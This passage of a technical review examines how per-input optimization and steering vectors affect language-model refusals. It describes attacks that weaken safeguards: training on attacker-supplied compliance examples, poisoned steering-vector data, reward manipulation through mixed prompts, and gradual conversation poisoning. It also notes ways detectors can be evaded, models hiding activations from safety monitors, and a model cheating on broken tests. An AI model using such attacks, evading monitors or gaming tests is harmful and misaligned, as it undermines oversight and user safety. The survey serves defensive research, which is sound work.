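| Original, with vector from secure code | 0% | 0% |

In all six models tested, the vector from insecure code produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning it came from. The effect was largest in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 4% to 62%.

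The harmful vector comes from a model that the researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so this isn't a case of benign steering causing harm by accident. The secure-code vector is the closest the study comes to a benign one, and it did no measurable harm, although fine-tuning the weights on secure code did. But Cao and colleagues didn't adjust the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have been harmless only because it was shorter.

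"Broad misalignment" is also too strong a term for what they measured. The two benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model has stopped refusing. The original finding concerned harmful answers to ordinary questions, which a model can give while still refusing dangerous requests. The effect did spread well beyond code, since the harmful answers covered all 16 categories of request in the benchmarks.

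### What this means for the three accounts

The Goodhart account explains why nothing protected refusal. If a developer judges a JSON vector by the share of valid JSON, the score is the same whether the model refuses harmful requests or fulfills them. The account therefore implies that safety could change in either direction, and the vectors of Li, Fastowski and colleagues did move it both ways. Including safety in the objective should also help, and it did in a small test by Xiong and colleagues. A vector built partly from refusals of harmful requests left Llama-3's attack success rate at 5%, compared with 36% for the compliance vector and 4% without steering. But most of these vectors are simple averages that no one optimized very hard. The account explains why a change in safety could go unnoticed, while the overlap with the refusal direction helps explain which way safety changed and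 by how much.

The adversarial account fits less well because nobody searched for a weakness. Refusal does seem to have the kind of weak point this account describes, a direction in which a change has an unusually large effect. But the trait and JSON vectors affected it even though they were computed from averages over examples unrelated to refusal. A gradient method wouldn't need a hostile objective to find this direction either, but these studies don't show that it would do so more often than averaging does.

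The evidence least supports the idea that steering weakens refusal by pushing activations off-distribution. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues reversed their steering vectors, the effects on safety roughly reversed too. A vector and its reverse move activations the same distance, so distance alone can't explain why one weakened refusal and the other strengthened it. In Xiong and colleagues' map of activations, steering moved those for harmful requests toward those that harmless requests normally produce, which are within the model's usual distribution.

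Cao and colleagues' tests at different strengths show the two kinds of damage separately, because the model became harmful well before it stopped writing clearly. With the vector at its original size, the model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. This rose to 37.4% at two and a half times that size and fell to zero at five times, when only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

Xiong and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both cite a 2025 finding by Anton Korznikov and colleagues that steering with even random vectors can weaken refusal. But the random rotations in *Angular Steering* mostly had little effect, perhaps because the studies steered at different strengths. Li, Fastowski and colleagues did not include a random-direction control, so their experiments can't show how much of the damage would have occurred with a random direction.

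The evidence that steering left the models' general abilities intact is also weaker than it looks. Each of the four Qwen models got the same score on a factual recall test with and without steering, to the first decimal place, which would be surprising if the vectors had been active during the test. Gemma scored 22% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

### The missing tests for per-input methods

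No published work appears to measure refusals under SLOT, LatentSeek, LTPO or GradCuit. The *SLOT* paper comes closest to the issue when it lists "risks to model alignment and fairness" among the general problems of adapting language models at test time, but it doesn't test for them.

The steering results don't predict the outcome of such a test, because a per-input method computes a new change for each request, and that change may be much smaller than the one used in steering. But how each method works suggests what to look for.

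Li and colleagues designed LatentSeek's grading for mathematics, and a refusal gives no definite answer, so the model would probably grade it poorly. The update would then make the refusal's opening tokens less likely, which refusal may depend on most. LatentSeek would alter the first four to eight tokens of a 40-token refusal. The model might also give a refusal full marks or not grade it at all, and the outcome is harder to predict in those cases.

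GradCuit may affect refusal before it makes any updates. Yu and colleagues add a fixed sentence where a refusal would normally begin, and it reads like the start of a cooperative reply. If the model refuses anyway, the self-check could mark the refusal as a wrong answer, and the updates would then push the model away from refusing.

SLOT's vector makes the words of the request more likely, and a harmful request seldom contains the words that open a refusal. On arithmetic questions, the vector also suppressed "can", "will" and "should". The same effect on a harmful request might make "I can't help with that" slightly less likely. LTPO could instead make refusals more likely, because it favors confident predictions and a well-trained model may predict a refusal with high confidence.

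A basic test would run each method on a few hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones. For GradCuit and LTPO, it should include a version with the added sentence or placeholders but no optimization, since the added text might cause most of the harm. With 400 harmful requests, a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 6% would probably not be due to chance. The models and benchmarks are public, so the test would take little more effort than the accuracy tests researchers have already run.

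## New openings for an attacker

With an ordinary chatbot, an attacker can choose only the text the model reads. If the provider also optimizes the model during use, that text can influence how the optimization changes the weights or activations. No published work appears to attack SLOT, LatentSeek, LTPO or GradCuit in this way. The evidence comes instead from test-time training, which updates weights, and from fixed steering vectors, which people often build from shared data.

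The attacker may be a user who wants help that the model would normally refuse. The attacker may also be an outsider who wants to make the model worse for other people, or who plants text in a document that someone else will give the model.

### Four entry points

| What the attacker influences | Access needed | Does resetting after every input close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The input that defines the objective | Sending a request, or writing a document that someone else's request includes | No, because the attack works within one request |
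| Supplied examples or retrieved text | Uploading examples, or editing a source that the provider uses | No, if the examples come with the request or the provider reuses them |
| The reward signal | Sending requests that affect a vote or self-check, or tampering with a separate reward model | Only the part that builds up over several requests |
| State carried between inputs | Sending requests to the same conversation, batch or shared model | Yes, if the reset is complete |

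A reset protects users from one another. It doesn't protect the provider from a user who gets a harmful answer in a single request.

### Training on the request alone

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested attacks on models that reset their weights after every request. They used seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and generated ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Their main measure, the attack success rate at 10, is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

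In the simplest test, the program briefly trained the model to predict the words of the request, then let it answer. The request contained no jailbreak and the attacker supplied no other data, but the average attack success rate at 10 still rose from 4% to 17%. Most of the increase came from smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2% to 38%, while Llama-3-70B rose from 4% to 8%, a difference of two requests, and Qwen3-32B stayed at 2%.

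The 17% overstates what a typical provider would see, because it averages each model's highest result over several amounts of training. With the same amount of training for every model, the average would have been between 6% and 13%. The effect is probably real for some small models, since a second benchmark of 100 requests showed a similar rise, from 5% to 23%, also using each model's highest result. But when the researchers repeated the test on two models through a commercial training service, they got no harmful answers.

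### Training on the attacker's examples

The attack became far stronger when the attacker could choose some of the training data. The average attack success rate at 10 reached 95% when the model trained on a few examples of compliance with other harmful requests, and 93% when it trained on an opening the attacker had chosen for the answer. The compliance examples also worked on large models, with success rates of 94% on Llama-3-70B and 78% on Qwen3-32B.

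The training caused most of this. When Antonelli and colleagues put the same examples in the conversation without updating any weights, the average was 11%. This comparison used the same amount of training for every model, so it avoids the selection problem of the 17% figure.

The damage also spread beyond the subject of the examples. Training on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, led to success rates above 85% in almost every other category. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, with Qwen3-8B's refusals falling from 12.8% to 0.1%, so the researchers conclude that the models become more compliant in general. But the pattern is less consistent than they suggest, since Llama-3-8B's refusals of such requests rose from 30% to 58% in one configuration.

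This attack requires a service that trains on whatever examples a user submits, much like an ordinary fine-tuning service. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove refusals. No provider offered a dedicated service for test-time training, so Antonelli and colleagues used a commercial fine-tuning service for this part too, and an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights reached 100% there. Test-time training makes the problem harder to investigate because the altered model exists for only one request and leaves nothing to examine unless the provider stores the update.

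Training on retrieved text could extend this access to anyone who can edit a page that the system retrieves. Antonelli and colleagues include retrieval in their threat model, but their experiments use only examples that the attacker supplies directly.

### Broken answers that count as successes

Brief training on very little text can make a model repeat itself or echo the opening it learned. Such an answer may begin cooperatively but contain nothing harmful, and an automatic judge may still count it as a successful attack.

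To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 broken answers that their judge had wrongly called unsafe. When they added these to 300 answers that people had labeled, the judge's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They write that ordinary judges overstate attack success by up to 13 percentage points, which equals this fall in accuracy. But the size of the fall depends on how many broken answers they chose to add, so the error in another evaluation could be smaller or larger.

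Simple rules, such as a check for repeated text, caught 45 of the 50 broken answers. A second language model that checked whether each answer was meaningful caught all 50. The attack success rates above count only answers that passed the model's check. Safety tests of activation methods will need a similar check, because a large change to the activations can also produce incoherent text.

### Detecting a harmful update

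Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that a provider could run after each update. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer. It measures how surprising the model finds each opening, its perplexity, before and after the update. If an update makes compliance more likely, the perplexities should fall. The detector computes

d = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

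and flags the update if d is above a threshold set for that model. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold was 0.77. An average fall of 8 with a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.8, so the detector would flag it. An average fall of 8 with a standard deviation of 20 gives only 0.4.

In tests on four models, the detector flagged every attack and at most 2% of harmless updates. But the researchers set the thresholds using the same kind of attack they tested, in which the attacker trains on supplied examples. They warn that an attacker who learned or guessed the private questions could probably avoid detection. Because the detector checks for a consistent change across many harmful subjects, it may also miss an update that affects only one subject.

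### Poisoned data for steering vectors

An attacker can tamper with the example texts used to build a steering vector without changing the model's weights. People often build these vectors from pairs of texts that others have published, such as the same request with and without an instruction to answer in Spanish. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) altered 4% to 6% of the tokens in such texts so that the resulting vector would also suppress refusal. Across eight combinations of model and trait, the poisoned vectors led to harmful answers to 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than clean vectors. The poisoned vectors still produced the advertised trait about as often as clean ones, so a user who checked only for Spanish answers would notice nothing wrong.

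The attacker needs a copy of the target model's weights, which is easy to get if the model is open. Recomputing the vector from the published texts does not prevent the attack, because the attack is in the texts themselves.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found more reassuringly that steering mostly kept working until they had corrupted more than 10% to 20% of the examples. But they corrupted the data with random text, swapped labels or examples of another behavior, and didn't search for the most damaging changes. Their datasets were also larger, with 800 training pairs compared with 20. They recommend a method of averaging that gives less weight to unusual examples. This may not work against Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack, which changes many texts slightly and so may leave no unusual examples.

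The harm from a deliberate attack also lies more along the refusal direction than accidental harm does. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the overlap between ordinary steering vectors and the refusal direction, the effect on safety shrank by at most a quarter. The same repair removed about 82% of the increase that Aidakhmetov and colleagues had caused, presumably because their attack targeted that direction.

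*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes a growing exchange of ready-made steering vectors on public platforms, where a malicious vector could serve someone's commercial interests while appearing to work normally. Per-input methods avoid this risk because they compute their own vectors. But RE-Control loads a value function and ∇-Reasoner loads a reward model, and anyone who tampered with either could influence every update computed from it.

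### Rewards that follow the majority

An attacker can also influence a reward without changing the program that computes it. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested majority-vote training, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. They used competition mathematics problems mixed with other prompts and carried the updates forward from one question to the next.

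Mathematics problems alone had little effect on safety. Adding jailbreak prompts usually made the models safer. Attack success fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set and rose in one, from 82% to 94%.

The training that Khattar and colleagues tested seems to amplify the most uniform answers, which need not be the most common behavior. They explain that the program votes by comparing only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are in the minority. This explanation fits their results better than their conclusion that the training amplifies whatever behavior is already dominant, which doesn't fit the model that went from complying with 74% of a set of jailbreaks to complying with none.

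Two other mixtures made models less safe. Adding harmless instructions raised the success rate of attacks on all five models by 2 to 16 percentage points, with no attacker involved. Prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem had a larger effect. In one test, they raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from about 1% to 45% and reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics to 3.3%. With a different set of jailbreaks, the success rate for the same model rose less and later returned to normal.

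In one test, a simple filter that gave a reward only if the winning answer was a number worked against plain jailbreak prompts. It failed against the combined prompts because those answers contained a number.

An attacker could also degrade the service without getting any harmful answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.5% in mathematics after training on the problems alone, but only 18% to 22% when the researchers mixed in jailbreaks. The jailbreaks made up more than a third of the prompt stream in these experiments, though, and that is a large share for one outsider to control.

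Resetting the weights after each question would stop this buildup, but it wouldn't make the reward trustworthy. GradCuit's self-check, for example, takes the user's question as input along with the answer. Text in the question could therefore change the result of the check, which could then affect the direction of the updates or the decision to stop.

### Learning during a conversation

Some proposed systems keep learning throughout a conversation and reset only when it ends. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) simulated a service that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each user message. The attacker needs only ordinary chat access. In each of 100 test conversations, the messages moved gradually from a harmless subject to a harmful request, and the service did not train on that last request.

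Gradual escalation can work against a model with fixed weights too, so the researchers sent the same messages to a copy that didn't learn. The table shows the attack success rate at 10.

| Model | Weights fixed | Learning during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19% | 43% |

Learning added 22.25 points on average, or 13 points when the model gave only its most probable answer. For the two Qwen models, most of the attack's success came from the conversation itself, and a reset after every message wouldn't remove that part.

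The added risk depended on what the model learned from. Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the attacker's messages but trained on harmless text about the same subject, or on harmful text about another subject. Two other multi-turn attacks, which hide their purpose until late in the conversation, did not consistently work better when the model learned.

The effect also hardly spread to other requests. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B with the adapter it had learned in each conversation, but without the conversation's text. The model complied with 8% of the final requests from the adapter's own conversation and 2.1% of those from other conversations, compared with 1% for the unaltered model. Antonelli and colleagues, by contrast, found a broad loss of refusals. One likely reason for the difference is that their training examples included the beginnings of compliant answers,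 while Feng and colleagues trained only on the user's messages.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 100 attacks on Qwen3-8B, 73 of which succeeded, because the adapter didn't consistently lower perplexity on unrelated harmful subjects. When the researchers applied the detector after every message and kept the highest score, the original threshold flagged 80% of attacks but also 81% of harmless conversations. A separate classifier that screened incoming messages flagged all 100 attacks before the final request. That result covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would interrupt harmless conversations.

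### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first studied these risks in image classifiers that adapt to a whole batch of images. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that a few malicious images could change how a classifier labeled someone else's image. Many of these classifiers rescale their activations using the average over the batch. Suppose one activation averages 0 for ordinary images but is 20 for an attacker's images. If the attacker's images make up 5% of the batch, the average becomes 1, and the classifier subtracts 1 from that activation for every image in the batch.

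With 5% malicious images, the attack caused a chosen image to receive a chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time on a large benchmark of corrupted photographs. But the attacker in this test knew the current weights and could see the other images in the batch. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that 10 poisoned images, submitted before normal use began, reduced one adaptive classifier's performance by 34.37%.

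In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. In their tests, the attacker knew only the original weights, couldn't see other users' images and had to attack while the service was running. Under these conditions, versions of the two earlier attacks raised the average error of seven adaptation methods from 18.3% to only 20–22%.

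The correction is only partly reassuring, because Su, Li and colleagues then designed an attack for the realistic conditions, and it raised the average error to about 36%. The effect varied widely by adaptation method. Tent's error rose from 20% to 74%, while two methods that average their weights over time stayed between 17% and 21%.

Wu and colleagues left out methods that adapt to one image at a time, because those methods' predictions don't depend on other users' images. Per-input optimization has the same protection as long as the provider actually discards the vector.

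### How much carries over from weights to activations

Changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW·h to the layer's output for an activation h. A program could add that vector directly for one token, but other tokens would need different vectors. Suppose ΔW multiplies an activation's first number by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. Then ΔW·h is (0.1, 0.4) for the activation (1, 2) and (0.2, −0.2) for (2, −1), so no fixed vector can match the weight change for both.

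Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when activation changes can replace fine-tuning in a full transformer layer. For small changes, the two are nearly equivalent if the activation change comes late enough in the layer. Their activation method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. However, they trained a function that computes a different change for each activation, which is more flexible than a fixed vector.

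The equivalence weakens as the changes grow. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert trained adapters into steering vectors and bound the error of the conversion. If s is the strength of the adapter and C limits how sharply the activations curve as s changes, the error is at most

½ C s²

Doubling the strength therefore allows four times the error. Kunda and colleagues average over many prompts to get one reusable vector, which introduces a second error. A per-input method avoids this error because it computes a new vector for each prompt.

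Some adapters behave like fixed vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in most of the tasks it examines, the adapter changes activations along almost the same line for every token, even in unrelated text. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors performed almost as well as full fine-tuning in mathematics for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

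Per-input methods usually adjust far fewer numbers than these experiments did. For a model with 8 billion weights, 0.04% is 3.2 million numbers, while GradCuit adjusts about 53,000 and SLOT about 4,000. The smaller number probably limits how much new behavior an attacker could add, but it does little to protect the model's refusals, because the model can already write a harmful answer and a change along very few directions can stop it from refusing.

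Activation updates also give more direct control over the output, as Fort's scaling law suggests. But Fort chose both the target text and the score, and an outsider usually controls neither. An attacker can exploit per-input optimization only if a vector that suppresses refusal exists and the provider's own optimization loop favors it.

The clean-prompt result therefore applies most directly to SLOT, which also optimizes the model to predict the user's prompt. The effect would probably be smaller, because SLOT can only shift the odds of each word by a fixed amount. The 95% and 93% results don't apply to any of these methods as published, because none of them optimizes on examples or answers that a user supplies. Adding such a feature would make those attacks possible, and the poisoned steering vectors suggest that freezing the weights wouldn't prevent them.

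Poisoning that builds up over time should carry over least, but only if the reset works. SLOT's published code, for example, resets only when an external flag signals a new question. Gu and colleagues' method shares its vectors across a task by design, so one person's questions could affect another's answers if both belonged to the same task. Optimization that changes activations can also make monitors that read them less reliable, so a provider could have trouble using such monitors to catch these problems.

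## Ways to restrain the optimization

A provider can restrain the optimization by limiting how far it moves the activations, or by checking the result before a user sees it. Researchers have tried few of these restraints on per-input methods, so much of the evidence comes from work on sampling and on steering vectors.

### Tuning the pressure

The easiest way to restrain the optimization is to make fewer or smaller updates, though it is hard to know when to stop. This helps mainly against Goodhart and off-distribution failures. It helps less against adversarial failures, because even a small change to the activations can cause one.

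Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for methods that choose among samples. The developer first collects answers that have both a proxy score and a trustworthy rating, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles u and finds the number of samples n that satisfies

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u. At that n, the expected true quality has stopped rising. Suppose true quality equals u up to the 90th percentile and is zero above it. Expected quality is then 0.41 with one sample, 0.49 with three and 0.29 with ten. The equation gives n = 2.6, which HedgeTune rounds to 3. The procedure relies on the theorem that the quality curve turns at most once.

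HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule, which picks each sample with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, tuning λ gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top-scored answer. When the proxy consistently conflicted with true quality, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score.

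The equation doesn't carry over to gradient steps, because it requires knowing in advance how extra pressure changes the probability of each percentile. A developer can get the same information by running the loop on questions with known answers and recording accuracy after each step. But this gives a single setting for the whole set of questions, which may be too high for some of them and may become outdated when users start asking different ones.

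### Staying close to the starting point

A second restraint is to penalize movement away from the original activation, which mainly addresses off-distribution failures. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* derives such a penalty from probability theory. Its aim is to make base models write out their reasoning. A small classifier f, trained on about 2,000 pairs of answers with and without reasoning steps, estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to an answer with steps. The loop then looks for the most probable activation given that the condition c, written-out reasoning, holds. This is called the maximum a posteriori estimate:

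h* = argmax [log p(c | h) + log p(h)]

The classifier supplies the first term. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the activation is, and the paper assumes that plausibility falls with squared distance from the original activation h₀. In practice the loop therefore climbs

log f(h) − (λ/2) ‖h − h₀‖²

The method adds random noise at every update and stops when f exceeds 0.9 or after 200 updates. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.3% to 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the best of three steering vectors. The main table of the conference version gives 17.2%, although its other tables still give 18.2%.

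At the recommended λ of 0.01, the prior can hardly have restrained the optimization. With a step size of 0.1, the paper's initial value, the prior undoes 0.1% of the distance from h₀ at each update and would undo about 18% of it over 200 updates. In the paper's tests, the classifier scores and distances were nearly the same for every λ from 0 to 0.1. The derivation also requires each update to point almost exactly along the classifier's gradient, so the prior can change the update's direction only slightly.

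Raising λ above 0.01 reduced both accuracy and language quality. The drop in language quality is strange, because a higher λ strengthens the pull toward the original activation, which should make the text more like the model's usual writing. The added noise may be the cause. With a strong pull, the classifier's score levels off at a lower value, so the loop may never reach its stopping threshold and may add noise for all 200 updates.

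The stopping threshold probably did more than the prior to limit the optimization. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 13.6% to 18.2% and perplexity from 5.32 to 5.59. Raising it further to 0.99 added only about 0.2 points of accuracy, or three questions, and increased perplexity to 5.65.

A penalty also restrains the optimization least where the score is steep, and steep slopes are the danger in the adversarial account. The loop settles where the slope of the score equals λ times the distance moved, so a slope ten times as steep moves the activation ten times as far. A hard limit on the distance avoids this. *LatentWeave* makes six updates with a step size of 0.01 and caps the gradient's length at 1, so with plain gradient steps a vector could move at most 0.06, however steep the score.

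Limiting how many vectors the loop changes may help too. *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) optimizes latent vectors in models that answer questions about images. It got better results from updating half of the latent span than from updating all of it or updating a quarter or less. It also applies one penalty to the latent vectors and another to the logits, and the two together did at least as well as either alone.

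### Protecting the directions that other behavior uses

A plain distance penalty treats every direction alike, although some directions carry information that the model uses for many purposes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give each direction a cost based on how strongly ordinary text activates it. For a move from h to x, the estimated damage is

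(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and finds the least damaging x that points in the steering direction to a chosen degree.

Suppose a proxy score rises equally along two directions, and ordinary activations have a typical size of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. If the penalty multiplies each squared movement by the squared typical size, a unit move has a penalty of 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. To raise the score by 1, a plain gradient step moves 0.5 along each, for a total penalty of 25.25. The move with the smallest penalty is about 0.01 along the first and 0.99 along the second, for a total of 0.99. It moves the activation further but disturbs less of what the model normally uses. This fits Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that turning activations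 toward high-variation directions did the most damage.

Nguyen and colleagues report that estimated damage correlated strongly with lower accuracy on six benchmarks (r below −0.9). But they obtained the data points by varying the steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would probably correlate with lower accuracy too. A fairer test is to compare COAST with a rotation that treats all directions alike. On Llama-3.2-3B, COAST's steering success rate was 2.1 points higher, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On the other three models, the two methods were within a point of each other on both measures. Keeping the activations' length fixed may therefore matter more than weighting the directions differently.

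Using this weighting in a gradient loop also has two problems. First, it puts little penalty on movement in directions that ordinary text never exercises, where the later layers may respond unpredictably. Random moves in these directions are usually harmless, but an optimizer doesn't move randomly and may find the harmful ones.

The second problem is that preserving general ability doesn't preserve safety. In these experiments, successful steering meant getting the model to comply with harmful requests, and the benchmarks measured whether it still answered ordinary questions well. COAST lets users give chosen features extra weight, so a developer could penalize movement along the refusal direction, but Nguyen and colleagues don't test this.

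### Checking a change before keeping it

A loop can also generate a new continuation after each change and keep the change only if the new text scores higher. Yu and colleagues define the proper goal of LatentSeek-style methods as the expected reward of the text that the model generates from the altered vectors, which a score for the old text doesn't measure. LatentWeave therefore regenerates everything from the start of the current segment after every update and leaves earlier, accepted segments unchanged.

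Having a judge score a fresh continuation can catch many adversarial and off-distribution failures, because a damaged activation tends to produce text that a reasonable judge scores low. It can't catch a Goodhart failure, in which the judge scores a worse output higher. Suppose a judge gives a correct solution 6 out of 10 and a fluent but wrong one 8. If the model starts with the correct solution, a test that accepts only higher scores will allow a change to the wrong one and then reject any change back.

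*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) keeps the best-scoring result from the whole run because its score rises and falls during optimization. This protects against a bad last step, but it has the same weakness of selecting for whatever the score overrates.

A gentler rule accepts candidates with a probability that rises with their score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies such a rule to sampled sequences of latent reasoning, and notes that always taking the top score works well only if the scorer is nearly perfect. The probabilistic rule will sometimes keep a lower-scoring candidate, which helps if the score is wrong but gives a worse result if it is right.

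### A safety filter is also a proxy

A separate filter can block unsafe answers before the scorer chooses among the rest, but it can miss some. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a system that samples N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The returned answer can pass the filter and still be unsafe, which they call safety hacking.

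The danger depends on more than how often the filter makes mistakes. Let a be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above some threshold. Let b be the same probability for unsafe answers. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least

(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The risk is that at least one unsafe answer clears the threshold and no safe answer does. If safe answers never score that high and 1% of samples are unsafe answers that do, the probability of this is at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. A better filter only increases the number of samples needed. If it reduces the rate of such answers to one per thousand, the probability reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples.

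In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers that passed. With one sample, 2.3% of returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. The share of unsafe answers did not rise this way when the returned answer was picked at random from those that passed.

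The effect was much smaller with real models. The researchers sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier. They used another classifier, from HarmBench, to determine which answers were truly unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256, but with Skywork it fell to 6.8%. The table divides the results for 256 samples by cause.

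| Reward model | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

The filter and the candidates were the same in both rows, so the reward model's ranking caused the whole difference. The exact rates are less certain because the HarmBench classifier is also a learned proxy, so some of the measured safety hacking may be harmless disagreement between two classifiers.

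Wachi and colleagues also prove that limiting how far selection departs from the answers that pass the filter limits the damage. If a fraction κ of those answers is unsafe, and C measures how strongly the system concentrates on a few of them (C = 1 means no change), the final unsafe share differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

With κ = 2% and C = 1.5, the unsafe share can't exceed about 12%, however many samples the system draws. But this restraint can't remove the unsafe answers that already passed, and it also limits helpful selection. With Skywork, the restrained method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

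The proofs require independent samples from a fixed model. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive search could amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they don't test this. Gradient updates could increase both the share of unsafe answers that pass the filter and the chance that one of them is selected.

Adding the filter's rating to the proxy score would be even worse, because the loop would search directly for the filter's mistakes. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, warn of a related risk in training, where a model under pressure from a safety monitor can learn to hide its activations from the monitor. A filter is more useful as a final check whose rating the loop can't use.

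### Changing the model only when needed

Some methods intervene only at points where something seems likely to go wrong. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that intervenes when the model is uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token prediction exceeds a threshold. The method uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token, inserts it into the answer, and lets the model continue until the next uncertain point. It tries this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. The method is related to per-input activation optimization, but it changes tokens rather than activations.

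Lin and Zhang tested the method on an attack that starts the model's answer with compliant words. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.0% to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% when the reward model was used to choose the best of 64 samples. For a 3B model with a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

In a test with 100 harmful requests, raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the recommended one reduced inserted tokens from 16.2% to 9.7% of the text, while the number of successful attacks barely changed, from 25 to 26. When the inserted share fell to 6.3%, 38 attacks succeeded. Some, but not most, of the interventions were therefore unnecessary.

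Lin and Zhang also report that their method resists reward hacking. As they used more computation, best-of-n sampling reached higher rewards but eventually became less accurate on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, while their method kept improving. However, their method tried at most eight versions of a segment, and best-of-n chose among up to 48 whole answers. Their method's rewards also rose less, so it may simply have optimized the reward less strongly.

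Uncertainty is an imperfect trigger for optimization because a model can be confidently wrong, as Gu and colleagues found. A loop that acts only on uncertain tokens would not correct those errors, though it would do no additional harm there.

Meek and colleagues use a more specific trigger. They found a direction v associated with cheating on programming tasks, and they limit an activation's component along it to a maximum τ:

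h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

If the cap τ is 3, a component of 5 becomes 3 and a component of 1 stays the same. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B on problems with deliberately broken tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them without the cap and on 3% or fewer with it, and it solved about as many ordinary problems as before. A written instruction not to cheat worked just as well, reducing cheating to 2%, though the researchers expect instructions to become less effective in long tasks.

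The vectors in this experiment are fixed, but a similar limit could restrain a per-input loop. If w is the refusal direction, the program could restore any part of the refusal score that an update removes:

h ← h + max(0, w·h₀ − w·h) w

If an update reduced the score from 8 to 4, this correction would bring it back to 8. No published work appears to have tried it on a per-input method. It would probably give only partial protection, because removing the part of ordinary steering vectors that overlaps with refusal eliminated at most a quarter of their effect on safety.

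### Replacing the loop with one vector

The most thorough restraint is to do the search before release and use the same vector for every input. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Latent Steering*, compute the average difference between activations from correct and incorrect solutions. While the model answers, the program adds this vector wherever the activation is not aligned closely enough with it, which happens for about 30% of tokens, and takes no gradient steps. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B took 5.2 seconds per problem with this method and 47 seconds with LatentSeek.

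They also report that the vector raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.0% to 91.0%, but their own ablation undermines this claim.

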